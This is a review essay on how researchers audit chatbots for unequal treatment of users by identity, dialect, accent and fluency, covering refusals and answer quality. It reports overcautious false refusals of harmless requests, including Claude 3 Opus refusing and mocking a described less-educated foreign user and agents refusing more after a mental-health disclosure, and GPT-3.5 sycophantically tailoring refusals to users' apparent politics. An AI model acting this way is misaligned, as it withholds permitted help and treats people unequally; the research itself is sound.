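A biography may also change the answers regardless of which group it mentions. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, Gemma's refusal rate, counting requests for clarification, was 4.5 percent without a biography, 20.7 percent when the user was "White Male and a Sales Executive", and 28.9 percent when "Black" replaced "White". The gap between the Black user and no biography is about 24 points, but only about 8 of those points come from changing the race. A fair test therefore compares one biography with another. Such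 a test can show that a model responds to a declared identity, but not how often real users encounter the problem.

A first name is a subtler cue to identity, and some products have access to it. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and when Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2024, it had access to the name in about 15 percent of the user's chats. They took the first message from a large number of real conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. This method keeps the request realistic and identical across names, and directly tests whether storing a name changes the service.

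Names also carry other information, such as age, religion and social class, and they can signal a user's identity too weakly for a model to detect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models to guess the user's race. When told that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 guessed correctly 99.3 percent of the time. When given only a first name common among Black Americans, it guessed "Black" between 8.6 and 35.6 percent of the time, depending on the list of names. So if a test with names finds no gap, the model may treat the groups equally, or it may have failed to infer the user's group. Such a test also misses any gap that comes from how people write or what they ask about, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

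### Rewriting a request in another dialect

Every message is written in some dialect, so this signal of identity is present even when users say nothing about themselves. To use it in matched prompts, a researcher needs two versions of a request that differ only in dialect, and these are difficult to produce.

Harvey and colleagues use a set of paired tweets to show how this can go wrong. Each pair contains a tweet that an earlier project had classified as African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and an online worker's "translation" of it into Standard American English. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had used these pairs to test whether language models associated the people who wrote the original tweets with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and crime.

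The translations changed formality and swearing as well as dialect. Workers were told to correct punctuation, write out abbreviations such as "lol" and delete emoticons, which made the standard version more formal. They were supposed to keep swear words, apart from one racial slur, but often removed them. Harvey and colleagues searched for common swear words and found more in the original than in its translation over 10 percent of the time. Other research has found that models respond more offensively to offensive prompts, so some of the negative associations could be reactions to swearing.

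This measure fails what Fairlearn calls substantive validity, which requires a measure to include everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. It mixed dialect with formality and profanity. The critique doesn't show that Hofmann and colleagues' conclusion was wrong, since most pairs probably had the same amount of swearing. Repeating the test on pairs matched for formality and swearing would show how much of the effect remains.

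Harvey and colleagues also question the ecological validity of such tests, which is how well their findings carry over to the real situation a researcher wants to understand. Hofmann and colleagues asked models to choose a criminal sentence for the person who wrote a tweet. That can reveal an association inside a model, but people using a shopping assistant ask different questions, such as whether a jacket is washable. Harvey and colleagues recommend starting a product audit with requests that the product's users would plausibly send.

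Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites Standard American English according to fixed rules, put those requests into different dialects. The rules come from eWAVE, a database in which linguists recorded how common 235 grammatical features are in dozens of varieties of English. The program finds places in a sentence where a feature of the chosen dialect could occur. It applies the feature every time if it is obligatory in that dialect, 60 percent of the time if it is moderately common, and 30 percent of the time if it is rare. For example, some dialects can drop the verb "to be", so "Is this jacket machine washable?" may become "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus handled this change badly. The program's developers asked speakers of several dialects, including African American and Indian English, to check that the results were grammatical.

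Multi-VALUE's rules are explicit, so anyone can see what changed, unlike when a language model does the rewriting. Harvey and colleagues advise against using language models for this task because the models tend to exaggerate dialects. But Multi-VALUE changes only grammar and a few pronunciation spellings, not vocabulary. It also changes some dialects much more than others, because eWAVE lists 76 features for Appalachian English and only 32 for Chicano English. Many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, while some Appalachian ones changed so much that Harvey and colleagues discarded them and tried again. A smaller gap for Chicano English could therefore just mean that the program made fewer changes.

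The eWAVE database itself may be a weak foundation. For *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers, linguists where possible, to rate how common the features are in their own varieties of English. The ratings matched eWAVE's for only 34 percent of features. Some of the disagreement may be because *DialectLLM* defines dialects by country, while eWAVE often uses regions. Oh and colleagues also found that text rewritten using eWAVE tends to sound exaggerated or old-fashioned. In one example, another tool that combined eWAVE with a language model gave an Irish user the word "thou", which the Irish reviewers flagged as archaic. Oh and colleagues were building a competing tool, but this example is hard to dispute.

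Harvey and colleagues say that results from rewritten prompts are evidence of bias against *text* in African American or Singaporean English, and that only prompts written by people can be evidence of bias against Black Americans or Singaporeans. A missing verb may worsen a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot has not inferred the user's race. Tonneau and colleagues found a clear case of this in the model OLMo 2, which never guessed that a user was Black from dialect alone, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the two other models they tested.

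### Imperfect English and recorded voices

Studies of non-native English have a similar problem, since a learner's message may differ from a fluent speaker's in spelling, vocabulary, organisation and content at once. Zhou and colleagues tried to separate these differences. They took real chatbot requests from Chinese-speaking users and had a language model translate them into English at chosen levels of skill, from 1 to 4 on each of five scales from a standard guide for grading learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. The resulting dataset has 190,911 versions.

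The design holds the user's original intention roughly constant. People who compared 100 translations with their sources rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning. The judge also saw a clean translation of each request, so that it would score the answer against what the user had wanted. Some meaning was still lost. The content scale is a particular concern because it covers how deeply a writer develops ideas, so a request with a low score may give the chatbot less information. The method can show which features of imperfect English lower the quality of answers. It is less suited to estimating how much worse the answers are for real learners, because a language model's imitation of a learner may differ from real learners' writing, and the study covers only one first language.

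For spoken requests, the cleanest design uses an artificial voice to read the same text in several accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* used this design, and so did Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, with cloned voices. It removes differences in wording, but the quality of the artificial speech can vary with the accent. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues therefore used a program that scores how natural speech sounds to check that no accent sounded noticeably worse. They also asked the models to identify the accents. The best model was right 25 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for guessing among six accents. So a difference in a model's answers between accents doesn't show that the model has recognised the accent.

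*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) used about 71 hours of spoken multiple-choice questions in several languages and accents. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but the test is somewhat less realistic because few people ask voice assistants questions in that format.

Recordings of people using a system in their own voices are realistic, but speakers also differ in their microphones, hesitations and choice of words. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* had participants speak to a system both in their own voices and through software that made them sound like someone else. If the service changes when the same person asks the same thing in a different voice, the voice is the likely cause, provided the software didn't garble the words.

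### Logs of real users

Logs avoid the problem of realism because the users and their needs are genuine. The largest public source is WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from people who got free access in return for sharing their chats. A log study can hold the system fixed, as *RAW* did by comparing only conversations with the same version of a model, almost all at the same settings. But it can't control what users ask for, so a group that receives more refusals may have asked for more things that the rules forbid.

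Researchers also have to work out who the users were. WildChat records a country, a state and a scrambled version of the user's internet address, but not race, sex or first language. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used the addresses to link conversations and found about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. It treats its results about individual users with caution because a family may share one address and one person may have several. The users are also probably not typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests they are more technically skilled than most people, since the chatbots were on a website for machine-learning developers.

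Choosing which conversations to study can remove evidence of unequal service. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) kept only WildChat's English conversations, then dropped those in which the chatbot refused at once. This was reasonable for analysing substantive exchanges. But a study of unequal service that reused the sample would miss people writing in other languages, who include many of those most likely to be badly served, and would also miss immediate refusals, the most obvious form of bad service.

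Logs can therefore show how well a system served the people who used it, but not whether it served equal requests equally.

### How much the choice of signal matters

These signals don't seem to measure the same thing, so researchers can't simply pick the most convenient one. Weeber and colleagues tested seven models on writing and advice tasks for differences by age, gender and race, a total of 24 combinations of task and attribute. Answers differed significantly in 20 of the 24 when users stated their identity in the message, in nine when the signal was an earlier conversation by a real person from the group, and in only one when it was a name in the system prompt. Weeber and colleagues consider real conversations the most realistic signal, although these also bring in their own topics and opinions.

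Tonneau and colleagues found that even the direction of a racial gap could depend on how race was signalled. They asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice in 14.8 million prompts, signalling race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, the model favoured Black users under at least one signal and white users under another, by statistically significant margins. An auditor who used a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about a third of the time, though the majority isn't necessarily right.

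These experiments measured differences in advice rather than in quality. The medical questions, for example, were yes-or-no questions about whether to see a doctor, and a group that gets "yes" more often isn't always better served. Measures of quality probably have the same problem, though. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting each result separately. They also point out that more realistic signals tend to change other things in the prompt. Dialect changes the wording of the request itself, while a label such as "Black male" changes almost nothing else.

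### What an outside auditor can afford

The best evidence would come from many real speakers of each dialect using the product for their own purposes. Harvey and colleagues call this the gold standard but did not meet it. Recruiting and paying people is expensive, and auditors outside the company usually have less money than those inside it, though they are more likely to publish what they find. If researchers refused to accept simulated users, much of the independent scrutiny of chatbots would probably disappear.

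Even a simulation can take a lot of work. Rufus had no interface for automated testing, so Harvey and colleagues entered 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's mobile app. They also built a copy by giving GPT-4o-mini instructions that someone online claimed to have extracted from Rufus. On the prompts they tried with both, the copy and Rufus matched more than 90 percent of the time on whether the answer expressed uncertainty. But the copy couldn't look up products, so they couldn't use it to test correctness.

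The cost argument for rewritten prompts is persuasive when the aim is to find faults. If a rewritten prompt makes a chatbot fail, the company can confirm the failure by trying the same prompt, and it doesn't need a perfect imitation of a dialect to fix the problem. The argument is weaker when the aim is to measure how much worse a group's service is, because that depends on how its members really write and what they ask. The company is much better placed than outsiders to measure this, because it has the logs and can afford to recruit the speakers.

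## Unequal refusals

A chatbot makes a mistake when it refuses a request that its rules allow (a false refusal) or answers one that they forbid. A false refusal leaves the user without help. A forbidden answer may hurt the user or someone else, for example by giving a person in crisis the details of a lethal dose. When developers reduce one kind of mistake, they often increase the other, because many harmless requests look like dangerous ones.

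A raw refusal rate mixes correct refusals with false ones. Suppose that a share p of a group's requests break the rules, and that the chatbot refuses a fraction h of those requests and a fraction f of the harmless ones. Its refusal rate for the group is r = p·h + (1 − p)·f. If groups A and B send matched prompts, p is the same for both, and the gap between them is

r_B − r_A = p(h_B − h_A) + (1 − p)(f_B − f_A).

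Suppose half of 100 matched prompts break the rules, and a chatbot refuses 40 of the 100 for group A and 50 for group B. The ten-point gap could arise because the chatbot refused ten harmless requests from B that it answered for A, which would be worse service for B. The same gap could arise because it refused ten forbidden requests from B that it answered for A. In that case B has lost nothing that the rules allow, and A has received answers that the rules forbid. If the prompts don't match, the share that break the rules can also differ between the groups, which is one reason why *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns against comparing raw refusal rates.

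The ambiguity disappears when every request is harmless, because p is then zero and any gap in refusal rates is a gap in false refusals. Quiz questions nearly meet this condition.

### Quiz questions from a man with little schooling

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) of MIT put short biographies of the user before multiple-choice questions. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The biographies differed in the user's schooling, command of English and country of origin. One describes a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate, and another describes Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and writes in broken English.

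The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3. Poole-Dayan and her co-authors counted a response as a refusal if the model didn't choose any of the answers on offer. These are the percentages of questions that each model refused:

| User described in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
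| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused to answer users described as less educated and foreign almost 11 percent of the time, three times its rate when the prompt included no user biography. Neither trait alone had this effect. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase for any group.

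On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker than when there was no biography. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the results depended on the model. In one comparison, where the biographies differed only in schooling and country, Claude answered 95.6 percent of the questions correctly with no biography, 94.8 percent for a well-educated Iranian, 91.7 percent for a less educated American and 69.3 percent for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in that comparison, but with another set of less educated biographies it fell by two or three percentage points regardless of country.

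Llama 3 dropped from 88.7 to 66.0 percent for the less educated Iranian, but also to 67.4 percent for the well-educated American. With six other biographies of highly educated users, it scored slightly higher than with no biography. Little schooling and the mere presence of a biography therefore don't explain the drop for the American, which may come from the wording of that biography. A refusal lowered the SciQ score as much as a wrong answer did, so part of Claude's lost accuracy is the same refusals counted again.

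The most quoted result is that 43.74 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users contained condescending, patronising or mocking language, which Poole-Dayan and her co-authors identified by reading the refusals. The figure was below 1 percent for highly educated users and for the other models. These are shares of refusals, not of all responses. If the 43.74 percent rate holds for the less educated foreign users, about one in twenty of Claude's responses to them contained such language.

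Some of the responses are clearly false refusals. Asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude told one user that the topic was unrelated to his fishing and old cars, and that he should ask a doctor. It gave every other user the correct answer, so it had the information and withheld it because of who was asking. In another case, Claude wrote that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

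In one of the stranger responses, to a question about investing to beat inflation, Claude spoke as the villager and wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". Apparently it took the biography for a character to play. The mistake is understandable, since the prompt gave the biography and then the question without explaining how they were related. A product that stores facts about a user would normally label them as such, so this failure may be rarer in practice.

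A response counted as a refusal if Claude failed to pick a listed option. This could include mocking but correct answers, such as the published example "I tink Greek and Roman statue were painted in vibrant color". The 11 percent therefore probably combines withheld information with botched role-play, and the paper doesn't separate the two. Poole-Dayan and her co-authors also acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. The experiment is good evidence that Claude 3 Opus withheld harmless information from one kind of described user, but much weaker evidence of how often a real person with little schooling and imperfect English would have met the problem.

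### Political arguments and forbidden information

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) deliberately chose borderline requests. They sent more than 225,000 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Some asked for a political argument or proposal, such as a case for nationalising all major industries or a way to dismantle public healthcare. Others asked for what the researchers called censored information, such as how people cheat on tests. The researchers kept only requests that the model had refused for at least one, but not all, of 22 trial users.

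A short biography preceded each request. GPT-3.5 itself wrote five biographies for each group: liberals and conservatives, men and women, four ethnic groups, three age groups, and fans of each National Football League team. GPT-4o then judged whether each response was a refusal, counting polite changes of subject as refusals.

The largest effect was political:

| Request | Refusal rate for conservative users | Refusal rate for liberal users |
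|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal-leaning | 68% | 40% |

Li and her co-authors call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user's views. The model also seemed to guess at politics that a user hadn't stated. To measure this, they listed the refusal rates for each biography q, one rate per request, and called the list r_q. They then compared it with the average lists for the conservative biographies, r_C, and the liberal ones, r_L. The score for a group Q is the average, over its biographies, of

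ρ(r_q, r_C) − ρ(r_q, r_L),

where ρ is a correlation. A higher score means that the model's refusals resembled those it gave to declared conservatives.

The scores followed American voting patterns. Older users scored as more conservative than younger ones, men as more conservative than women, and white users as more conservative than Black users, with Asian Americans and Latinos in between. The one Cuban American biography stood out as more conservative than the other Latino ones, as Cuban Americans do in opinion polls. The scores for fictional fans of football teams correlated with the politics of the teams' real fans at 0.42.

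This is convincing evidence that GPT-3.5 adjusted its refusals to the user's apparent politics, but it is harder to say who got worse service. If a conservative and a liberal each ask for both kinds of argument equally often, the model refuses the conservative 56 percent of the time and the liberal 58 percent. If each mostly asks for arguments from their own side, both are refused less often. People on either side who want to understand or rehearse the other side's case get worse service. The percentages also apply only to requests that Li and her co-authors selected because the model treated them inconsistently, so ordinary political questions would probably show much smaller gaps.

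The model refused requests for censored information from women more often than from men, from Asian Americans more often than from other ethnic groups, and from the oldest users least often. A serious ambiguity here is whether the model was wrong to refuse or wrong to answer. If a question about cheating on tests is harmless, women received worse service, but if the rules forbid it, the model was too lenient with men. Li and her co-authors acknowledge that users can suffer from guardrails that are too weak as well as too strict.

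The researchers also tested whether refusals depended on the particular biographies used. They generated a second set of five biographies for Black users and another for white users, with the same instructions as before, and compared each new set with the old one. Refusals differed significantly between two sets for the same group on requests for censored information, but not on political requests. Since most groups had only one set, a gap between "women" and "men" could come from the hobbies, jobs and turns of phrase that happened to be in ten short texts. The sets also differed in style, since the women's biographies mentioned their sex and the men's did not. This check doesn't undermine the political results, but the results on sex, age and ethnicity for censored information need repeating with many more biographies.

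### Asking for the rest of the sentence

Using harmless requests removes one ambiguity, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a refusal. Most of the result in Haq and Saldías's experiment with unfinished Wikipedia sentences depends on that decision.

The study tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B on 2,219 fragments about gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen never refused. With Gemma, changing "White" to "Black" in the user's biography raised refusals by 7.5 percentage points, after adjusting for some fragments being harder than others. Changing it to "Singaporean" lowered them by 1.8 points, so refusals did not rise for every minority.

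When dialect rather than a biography signalled the user's identity, refusals fell to about the level of a plain request in standard English, or lower. Gemma rarely refused the plain request either, so it is simpler to say that biographies raised refusals and dialect did not than to say, as Haq and Saldías do, that dialect gets past the safety filters.

All but 38 of the 1,743 Gemma responses counted as refusals were evasions, mostly requests for the rest of the prompt, so the finding depends on whether evasions should count as refusals.

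Haq and Saldías give several reasons for counting requests for more text along with open refusals. The instruction asked for a one-sentence response, which such a request doesn't provide. A needless question also leaves the user with no answer and more work, just as an open refusal does. Finally, the fragments were identical for every user, so if they were simply confusing, Gemma should have failed all users about equally often. Instead, it completed 706 of them for some users and not for others, and among these it failed the self-described Black user significantly more often than the white one.

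The argument that Black users got worse service in this test is persuasive. The two prompts differ by one word, and having to explain yourself 29 times in 100 instead of 21 is worse service whatever the reason. The 706 fragments add little, though. Gemma responded once to each fragment per type of user, and a model whose responses vary from one run to the next would produce some mixed results even if identity had no influence. The overall rates already show that the failures were more common for Black users.

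The argument doesn't establish the proposed explanation that words for identity set off safety filters. Asking for the rest of a sentence is not a safety measure, and misunderstanding can also depend on who seems to be asking. Every biography described a sales executive who needed help, so Gemma may have been primed for a work task and misinterpreted half a sentence about anarchism. That could explain why all the biographies raised refusals so much.

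The safety explanation can't account for the difference between "Black" and "White". Some evidence favours it, since Gemma refused fragments on politics and religion more often than those on gender when the prompt included a biography. But political fragments may just be harder to finish. Repeating the test with complete questions would be an easy way to find out.

### Open refusals and evasions

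Counting only open refusals would also be a mistake. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, users aged 13 to 17 received the fewest stock refusals of any age group, because the model tended to change the subject instead. A researcher who searched only for "I'm sorry" would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT helped this age group most often.

Searching for phrases can also miss refusals for trivial reasons. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) compared how often Llama 3.1 8B refused prompts that mentioned North Koreans and prompts that mentioned Americans. The filter at first missed twenty refusals because the model's output had a curly apostrophe in "can't". Including them raised the refusal rate for prompts about North Koreans from 1.15 to 1.76 times the rate for prompts about Americans. These groups are the people named in the prompts, who may not be the users, but the same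 error could occur in any study that uses a filter.

Kashif and colleagues also note that many bias audits discard refusals before scoring the remaining responses. A model can then refuse one group constantly and still pass. Including the refusals didn't help much. The model judges that could tell biased responses from unbiased ones mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased, so the group that the model refused more often appeared to be treated better. A judge that sees one response at a time can't detect that another group got an answer.

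Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each group's refusal rate next to the content scores. They also recommend a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer, much as Khorramrouz and Levy separated partial refusals from full ones.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated any of these three experiments on the leading models of late 2025 or 2026, so the figures for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 don't show how Anthropic's or OpenAI's current products treat users.

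Refusal rates can change greatly between versions of a model. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured false refusals in 16 open models, which anyone can download and run. They told each model to take on one of 15 identities, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and then do a harmless task, such as rating how offensive a text was. When rating offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4 percent of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1 percent. The rate rose for Google's Gemma, from 0.2 percent for the first 7B model to 13.2 percent for Gemma 2 9B.

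The choice of model and task mattered more than the identity, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that people have overestimated the effect of identities. This finding doesn't apply directly to users, because the prompts specified whom the model should imitate, not who was asking. But it is a good reason not to assume that a new model refuses in the same way as its predecessor.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) is the recent study most similar to the GPT-3.5 experiment. It gave models a biography stating the user's politics, race, gender, age and education, then had them answer questions from national election surveys on a five-point scale. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of the time on the first attempt. The rate was 25.5 percent for conservative users, 16.2 percent for liberals and 11.9 percent for users described as neutral. By race, Haiku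 refused white users most often, at 22.0 percent.

Among the other models, GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4 percent. Neither had a gap as large as five points for any characteristic, including education. But Luna's overall rate is so low that a smaller gap could still be large in proportion. Most of the open models refused less than 1 percent of the time, but Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives 13.5 percent of the time and liberals 3.1 percent.

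The results for Gemini depend on what counts as a refusal, as they did for Gemma. Even after repeated attempts, Gemini gave a usable rating for only 59 percent of the prompts that included a biography. Its other responses were mostly general overviews of the issue that gave no number. Gemini gave no usable rating for 47 percent of conservative users' prompts and 37 percent of liberal users', a gap that didn't appear in the rate of open refusals.

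It isn't clear that any of this is worse service. Haiku refused 72 percent of the questions on abortion, and a company may reasonably prefer that its chatbot not give opinions on abortion. If so, the model's mistake was giving liberals opinions it should have given no one. If the rules allow such opinions, conservatives were wrongly refused more often. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues set out to measure shifts in political stance, and their data can't show which is true.

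Better evidence of false refusals comes from a study of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as search or a calendar. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) used a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with harmless versions. Some prompts began with a generic biography of a project coordinator who likes films, and others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that biography.

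Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 percent of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1 percent with the dull biography and 46.0 percent with the extra sentence added. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 19.3 to 27.8 and then to 32.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose less, from 11.4 to 13.1 and then to 15.9 percent. For Opus and Haiku, the harmless details about work and hobbies raised refusals more than the disclosure in the extra sentence did.

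The extra eight points for Opus are still troubling, because a user may have mentioned a mental health condition months earlier to a product that stores such details. Yildirim describes the effects of disclosure as modest, and not all of them remained reliable after a correction for the number of comparisons. The study also adds the sentence to one biography and nothing to the other. A fairer comparison would add another personal fact of the same length to the second biography, such as a broken leg, to test whether mental health itself makes the difference.

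People who ask a chatbot about their mental health may fare better than those who mention their mental health before an unrelated task. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) put 50 real questions from a counselling website to ChatGPT 5.3 in March 2026. They asked each question as written, with a statement that the user was straight, and with a statement that the user was, for instance, lesbian or transgender. They ran each version three times, which produced 450 responses.

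ChatGPT refused none of the fifty questions. Fifty are too few to rule out a small gap, and questions about loneliness or a break-up are unlikely to trigger a refusal. The answers to LGBTQIA+ users were not noticeably less complete or less supportive, but they contained more unsupported assumptions, such as linking a user's distress to their identity when the question hadn't, and occasional stereotypes.

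## Unequal quality of answers in English

A chatbot that never refuses can still serve some people worse by giving them wrong, vague or irrelevant answers. Three studies looked for such gaps among people writing in English. Their findings differ but can all be true, because each study changed something different about the user. When Harvey and colleagues rewrote shopping questions in other dialects, Amazon's assistant Rufus failed far more often on some of them. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller but consistent drop in quality when requests read like a learner's English. Eloundou and colleagues changed only the user's name and found no difference in quality.

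### A shopping assistant and a missing verb

Harvey and colleagues propose five steps for auditing a chatbot: choose a target, collect realistic requests, rewrite them in several dialects, collect the responses, and score them. They chose Amazon's chatbot Rufus partly because tens of millions of American customers can use it. Amazon also built Rufus on its own language model, so earlier tests of GPT models were weak evidence of how it would behave. Rufus combines that model with a search of the product catalogue and customer reviews, and typing questions into the app tested the whole system.

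Harvey and colleagues took the requests from Amazon's announcements. Some were suggested questions for shoppers, such as "What to consider when buying running shoes?", and others were questions Amazon said shoppers had been asking. When a question concerned a specific product, the researchers picked an item at random from the first page of search results and started the chat from there. Since Amazon had advertised these questions, they should have been easy for Rufus to answer.

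Harvey and colleagues used the rewriting program Multi-VALUE to put each question into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the standard American original. They also made every version less formal in stages, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors such as doubled or swapped letters. People make typing errors in every dialect, but the errors may worsen answers more in some dialects than in others. This produced 720 prompts, 120 for each variety.

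Rufus gave the same response whenever the researchers repeated a prompt, so they asked each question once and cleared the chat history between questions. They then marked by hand whether each answer was unsure or incorrect. In one case, a typing error had turned "OLED", a type of screen, into "olde", and Rufus incorrectly answered that "Olde TVs" were known for "their vintage aesthetic".

Rufus gave unsure answers significantly more often when the question was in Indian or Singaporean English than when it was in standard American English. It gave incorrect answers significantly more often for those two dialects and for African American English. Harvey and colleagues report no significant difference for Appalachian or Chicano English, but Multi-VALUE had left many of the Chicano prompts unchanged. Typing errors widened the gaps. Even when both versions of a question contained errors, Rufus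 was incorrect significantly more often in Singaporean English than in standard English.

Harvey and colleagues then found that one cause was leaving out "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?", which is common in African American and Singaporean English. When questions about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered 6 of 108 incorrectly (6 percent). When the verb was missing, Rufus answered 25 of 36 incorrectly (69 percent). In these failures, it searched for other products instead of answering, so someone asking about one jacket got links to different jackets.

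Rufus likely processed "This jacket machine washable" as a search because it resembles what people type into a search box. If so, speakers of standard English who type in shorthand would sometimes have the same trouble, which would be easy to test. The harm would still fall mostly on people whose grammar regularly drops the verb, even without Rufus inferring anything about their race or nationality.

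The missing verb can't explain all of the results. Indian English doesn't commonly drop it, according to the database behind Multi-VALUE, yet Rufus also gave incorrect answers significantly more often to prompts in Indian English. Some other feature of those prompts must have caused the additional errors, but the audit did not identify it.

The two failure rates also don't measure how much worse Rufus works for a real speaker of African American English, because that depends on how often the person drops the verb when typing. Suppose a shopper's product questions fail 6 percent of the time with the verb and 69 percent without it. If the shopper drops it in one question out of ten, about 12 percent of the questions will fail, twice the rate for someone who always includes it. If the shopper drops it half the time, about 38 percent will fail. In the study by Oh and colleagues, native speakers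 found such rewriting rules exaggerated, which gives some reason to expect a failure rate nearer 12 percent, but only real messages to Rufus could show the actual rate.

### Repairing the failure

Amazon could address this gap by training Rufus on questions that omit "to be", whereas most audits of this kind suggest no obvious fix. If Rufus then failed on these questions only as often as it does on questions that include the verb, it would fail on two of the 36 instead of 25.

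Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini. Because they could test the copy automatically, they ran Multi-VALUE several times on each question and sent 1,620 prompts instead of 720. Like Rufus, the copy gave unsure answers more often when the prompts were in the less prestigious dialects. It ran on OpenAI's model, so the problem is probably not limited to Amazon's.

The copy couldn't look up products, so evidence from it can't show whether other shopping assistants also turn a question without a verb into a search.

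Training on dialect seems to help models recognise it. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on conversations in nine national varieties of English. They then tested whether it could identify the variety of real texts from an established collection, given nine options. Its accuracy rose from 38.9 to 58.3 percent. This is only indirect support for training on dialect as a repair, because a model that recognises a dialect may still answer its speakers poorly.

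Their work also suggests that the repair should not make an assistant imitate how its users talk. Native speakers compared answers that imitated users of their dialect with answers that used only the features linguists considered suitable for an assistant. They preferred the more restrained answers in about 81 percent of pairs and the imitations in 4 percent. So Rufus probably shouldn't drop verbs in its answers, even though it needs to understand shoppers who do.

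Grammar is also only part of a dialect. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a British shopper who asks for red pants wants underwear, while an American assistant would put trousers in the basket. Multi-VALUE doesn't change vocabulary, so the Rufus audit could not have found such mistakes. The audit may have underestimated the problem in this respect, even if it exaggerated dialect grammar.

### Requests in a learner's English

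People still learning English may depend on a chatbot more than fluent writers do, because they want help with the writing itself. Zhou and colleagues built FABLE, a dataset of requests translated from Chinese at different levels of skill, to measure how learners' English affects the help they get. At the lowest level, one request begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". At the highest level, the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

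They sent 5,000 of these requests to 34 open-weight models. All the requests were for help with writing, such as summarising, editing, translating, or composing a letter or a story. A model judge, Qwen3.8-27B, gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5.

Zhou and colleagues then fitted a formula that relates the score to separate features of the request:

Q = α + β_C·C + β_V·V + β_L·L + β_M·M + β_S·log₁₀(S) + other factors + ε.

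Q is the answer's quality score. C, V, L and M are the request's levels of content, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capital letters and formatting), each from 1 to 4. S is the size of the model, α is a constant, and ε is the part of Q that the formula doesn't explain. The other factors are the lengths of the request and answer and the model's family. Each β is how much Q changes when one feature rises by a level and everything else in the formula stays the same.

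For the four features of the request, β ranged from 0.04 to 0.14. Improving one feature from the lowest level to the highest, a rise of three levels, would therefore add between 0.12 and 0.42 points. That is modest on a five-point scale, but few learners are weak in only one respect. If the smallest of the four effects is 0.04 and the largest is 0.14, together they add between 0.26 and 0.46 points per level, or roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points over three levels. This assumes, as the formula does, that the effects add up and that each step has the same effect.

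A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. Going from one end of a feature's range to the other was associated with a difference between half and twice that size. Zhou and colleagues conclude that less fluent users get answers like those of a much less capable model.

This conclusion may not hold for the leading chatbots of late 2026. The largest models tested had about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and none was a leading commercial system. The formula also treats size and fluency as separate influences, so it can show that larger models give better answers on average, but not whether imperfect English affects their answers less. Fitting separate fluency slopes for small and large models would be a simple test of this, and the result would matter to learners who use the best products.

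### Spelling, vocabulary and organisation

Zhou and colleagues write that the gap comes less from surface mistakes than from vocabulary and how ideas are developed in a request. Their results support this for the style of the answers but not for overall quality.

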